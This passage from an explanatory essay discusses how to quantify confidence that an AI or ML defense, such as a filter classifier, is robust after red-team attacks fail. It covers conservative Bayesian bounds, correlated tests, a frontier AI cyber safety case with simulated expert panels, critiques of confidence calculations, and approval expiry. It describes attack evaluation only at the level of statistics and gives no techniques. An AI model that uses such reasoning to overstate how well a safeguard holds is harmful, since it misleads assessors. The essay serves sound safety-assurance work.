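| Teams that have failed | Lowest confidence that the defense is robust | Lowest chance of surviving the next team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 48% |
| 3 | 10% | 73% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |

The middle column never changes, because β might be almost 1, and then every team would fail whether or not the defense was robust. A long record of survival can therefore support the prediction that the next similar team will fail, but it does not raise the worst-case confidence that no attack exists.

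The two columns also rely on different worst cases. After one failed attack, the chance of surviving another is lowest when β is about 0.24, not near 1. Salako and Muhammad describe the method's caution as relative because beliefs that are pessimistic for one question may not be pessimistic for another.

Evidence about the attackers can raise the middle column. If an assessor is 80% sure that β is at most 0.4, the worst case is an 80% chance that β = 0.4 and a 20% chance that β = 1. Confidence after one failed attack is then at least 18%. This lower bound can't exceed 36%, however many similar teams fail, because their failures can't rule out the possibility that none of them could have found the break.

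The method is more useful for systems that start with strong evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use it to explain why regulators can reasonably certify aircraft after limited flight testing, and say that the starting confidence needs to exceed 90%. If the starting confidence that an aircraft has no dangerous faults is 90% and it completes 100 flights safely, the worst-case chance that the next 900 are also safe is 93%. With a starting confidence of 10%, the worst-case chance after the same 100 flights is only 16%.

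The method also assumes independent tests, which are hard to find when attackers read the same papers. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative approach to tests that may be correlated, but the assessor still has to justify a model of how the tests are related.

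The reliability calculation also treats inputs as random, whereas an attacker chooses them. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input drawn from its expected use, and argues that the proportion of harmful inputs usually matters more in practice than whether any exist. That is sensible for chance conditions such as rain on a camera lens, but an attacker needs to find only one harmful input, however rare.

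### An attempt on a frontier AI safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate confidence in a small part of an argument that an AI system would not add unacceptable cyber risk. That part is the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven components, including detection of attacks within one day and the reliability of the supporting evidence.

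They combined the components in two ways that Bloomfield and Rushby propose. The product method multiplies the probabilities and assumes the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the probability that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower bound even if the components are not independent.

Multiplying illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9 gave an overall confidence of about 0.17. The second method gave zero, because the doubts added up to 1.5. To reach 95% overall by either method, each component would need a probability of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could justify such figures, especially for predictions such as whether executives would switch off a profitable system. The example also covered only a fragment of a safety case, and a complete one would have many more components.

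Barrett and colleagues tried to make the judgments more reproducible by asking a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to play 50 experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities, saw a summary of one another's answers, and repeated this for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, their estimates were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting site by the measure the researchers used. Of eight doubts about the cyber argument, the panel rated seven as 62% to 73% likely to be justified and one as 19% likely. Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, but that doesn't show the answers are accurate, because 50 copies of one model can all miss the same thing, just as five similar attacks can.

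Both methods for combining probabilities also penalize thoroughness, since every component that is in any doubt lowers the total. Assessors can adjust the results by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that this brings back the subjectivity the calculation was supposed to reduce. They conclude that reliable numbers are hard to get, although trying to produce them can improve the argument.

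The calculation is more useful for deciding where to work next. Suppose the filter team is 95% sure that it has dealt with each of its first five doubts and 50% sure that no untried attack would succeed. The two methods give 25% and 39%. Raising the first five to 99% increases these results only to 45% and 48%, and even certainty about all five would give only 50%.

### The case against the numbers

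Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway changed details in the proposals' examples and found that every method could give implausible results. Barrett and colleagues add that proponents had usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone recommends them for decisions about critical systems.

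Bloomfield and Rushby reply that earlier methods tried to judge an argument's logic and its probability at the same time. They check the logic first and calculate probabilities only for arguments that pass. This removes one source of absurd results, but as of 2024 they had not yet tried their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples. They also advise assessors to treat the absolute figures with caution and use them mainly for comparison.

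The criticism is especially strong for robustness. Nobody has measured β for a human team attacking a new kind of defense, and the starting probability can range from 3% to 60% even within one reference class. Someone could also copy a precise-looking 22% into a summary for managers without the assumptions behind it.

But a reader who leaves out the number still makes the judgment. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that a defense is robust. If one evaluation fails to break it and they conclude that it is more likely robust than not, they have implicitly assumed a miss rate below about 11%. Stating that rate lets a colleague ask what evidence supports it.

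Verbal arguments can also fail badly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that thorough, costly safety assessments can be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks what regulators should make of expensive analyses that are "so often wrong". Part of the answer is to record how often earlier assessments failed and apply that base rate to the next one.

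These calculations can't certify a defense, as the critics say, but they are still worth doing if the assessor gives ranges, states the assumptions, and checks whether reasonable changes to those assumptions would alter the decision.

### From a discount to a decision

The filter team could first narrow its claim. Its classifier would stay above 54% under any of the three past gaps, so 54% is much easier to defend than 60%. If the application needs 60%, the discount means this defense is not yet good enough.

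Another test helps most if it can find failures that earlier tests tend to miss. In the earlier example, a defense that had survived one test had a 17% chance of failing a second test of the same kind, but a 47% chance of failing one whose misses were independent of the first's. An assessor with money for one more test should therefore look for a team that uses different methods and did not help design the first attack.

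An expiry date limits how long anyone relies on an old result. Of the 48 post-quantum systems that survived the first round of NIST's competition, a quarter failed within the next five years, or about 6% a year. Nobody knows the failure rate for machine-learning defenses, and cheap AI attackers may raise it. If an assessor assumes that 20% of defenses fail each year and wants at least a 90% chance that no break appears before the next review, the approval should last about six months.

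Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach for aircraft, in which the first six months of safe operation help justify the next six. Six months without a reported break of a classifier are weaker evidence than six months of safe flights, because airlines must report accidents, while someone who breaks a classifier may keep quiet and go on using the attack.

If a wrong answer could cause serious harm, the critical claim should not depend on the defense alone. *TIGARS Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends designs that limit how much a system relies on any machine-learning component. It also warns against assuming that different safeguards fail independently.

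Suppose a door opens only if a camera recognizes a person and that person has a valid badge. An attacker can fool the camera half the time and get a working badge one time in 50. The chance of entry is 1% if the two are independent, but the people who prepare adversarial images may also be the ones who steal badges, so it could be as high as 2%. The owner can safely claim that the chance is at most 2%, because that limit depends only on the badge and would hold even if attackers could always fool the camera.
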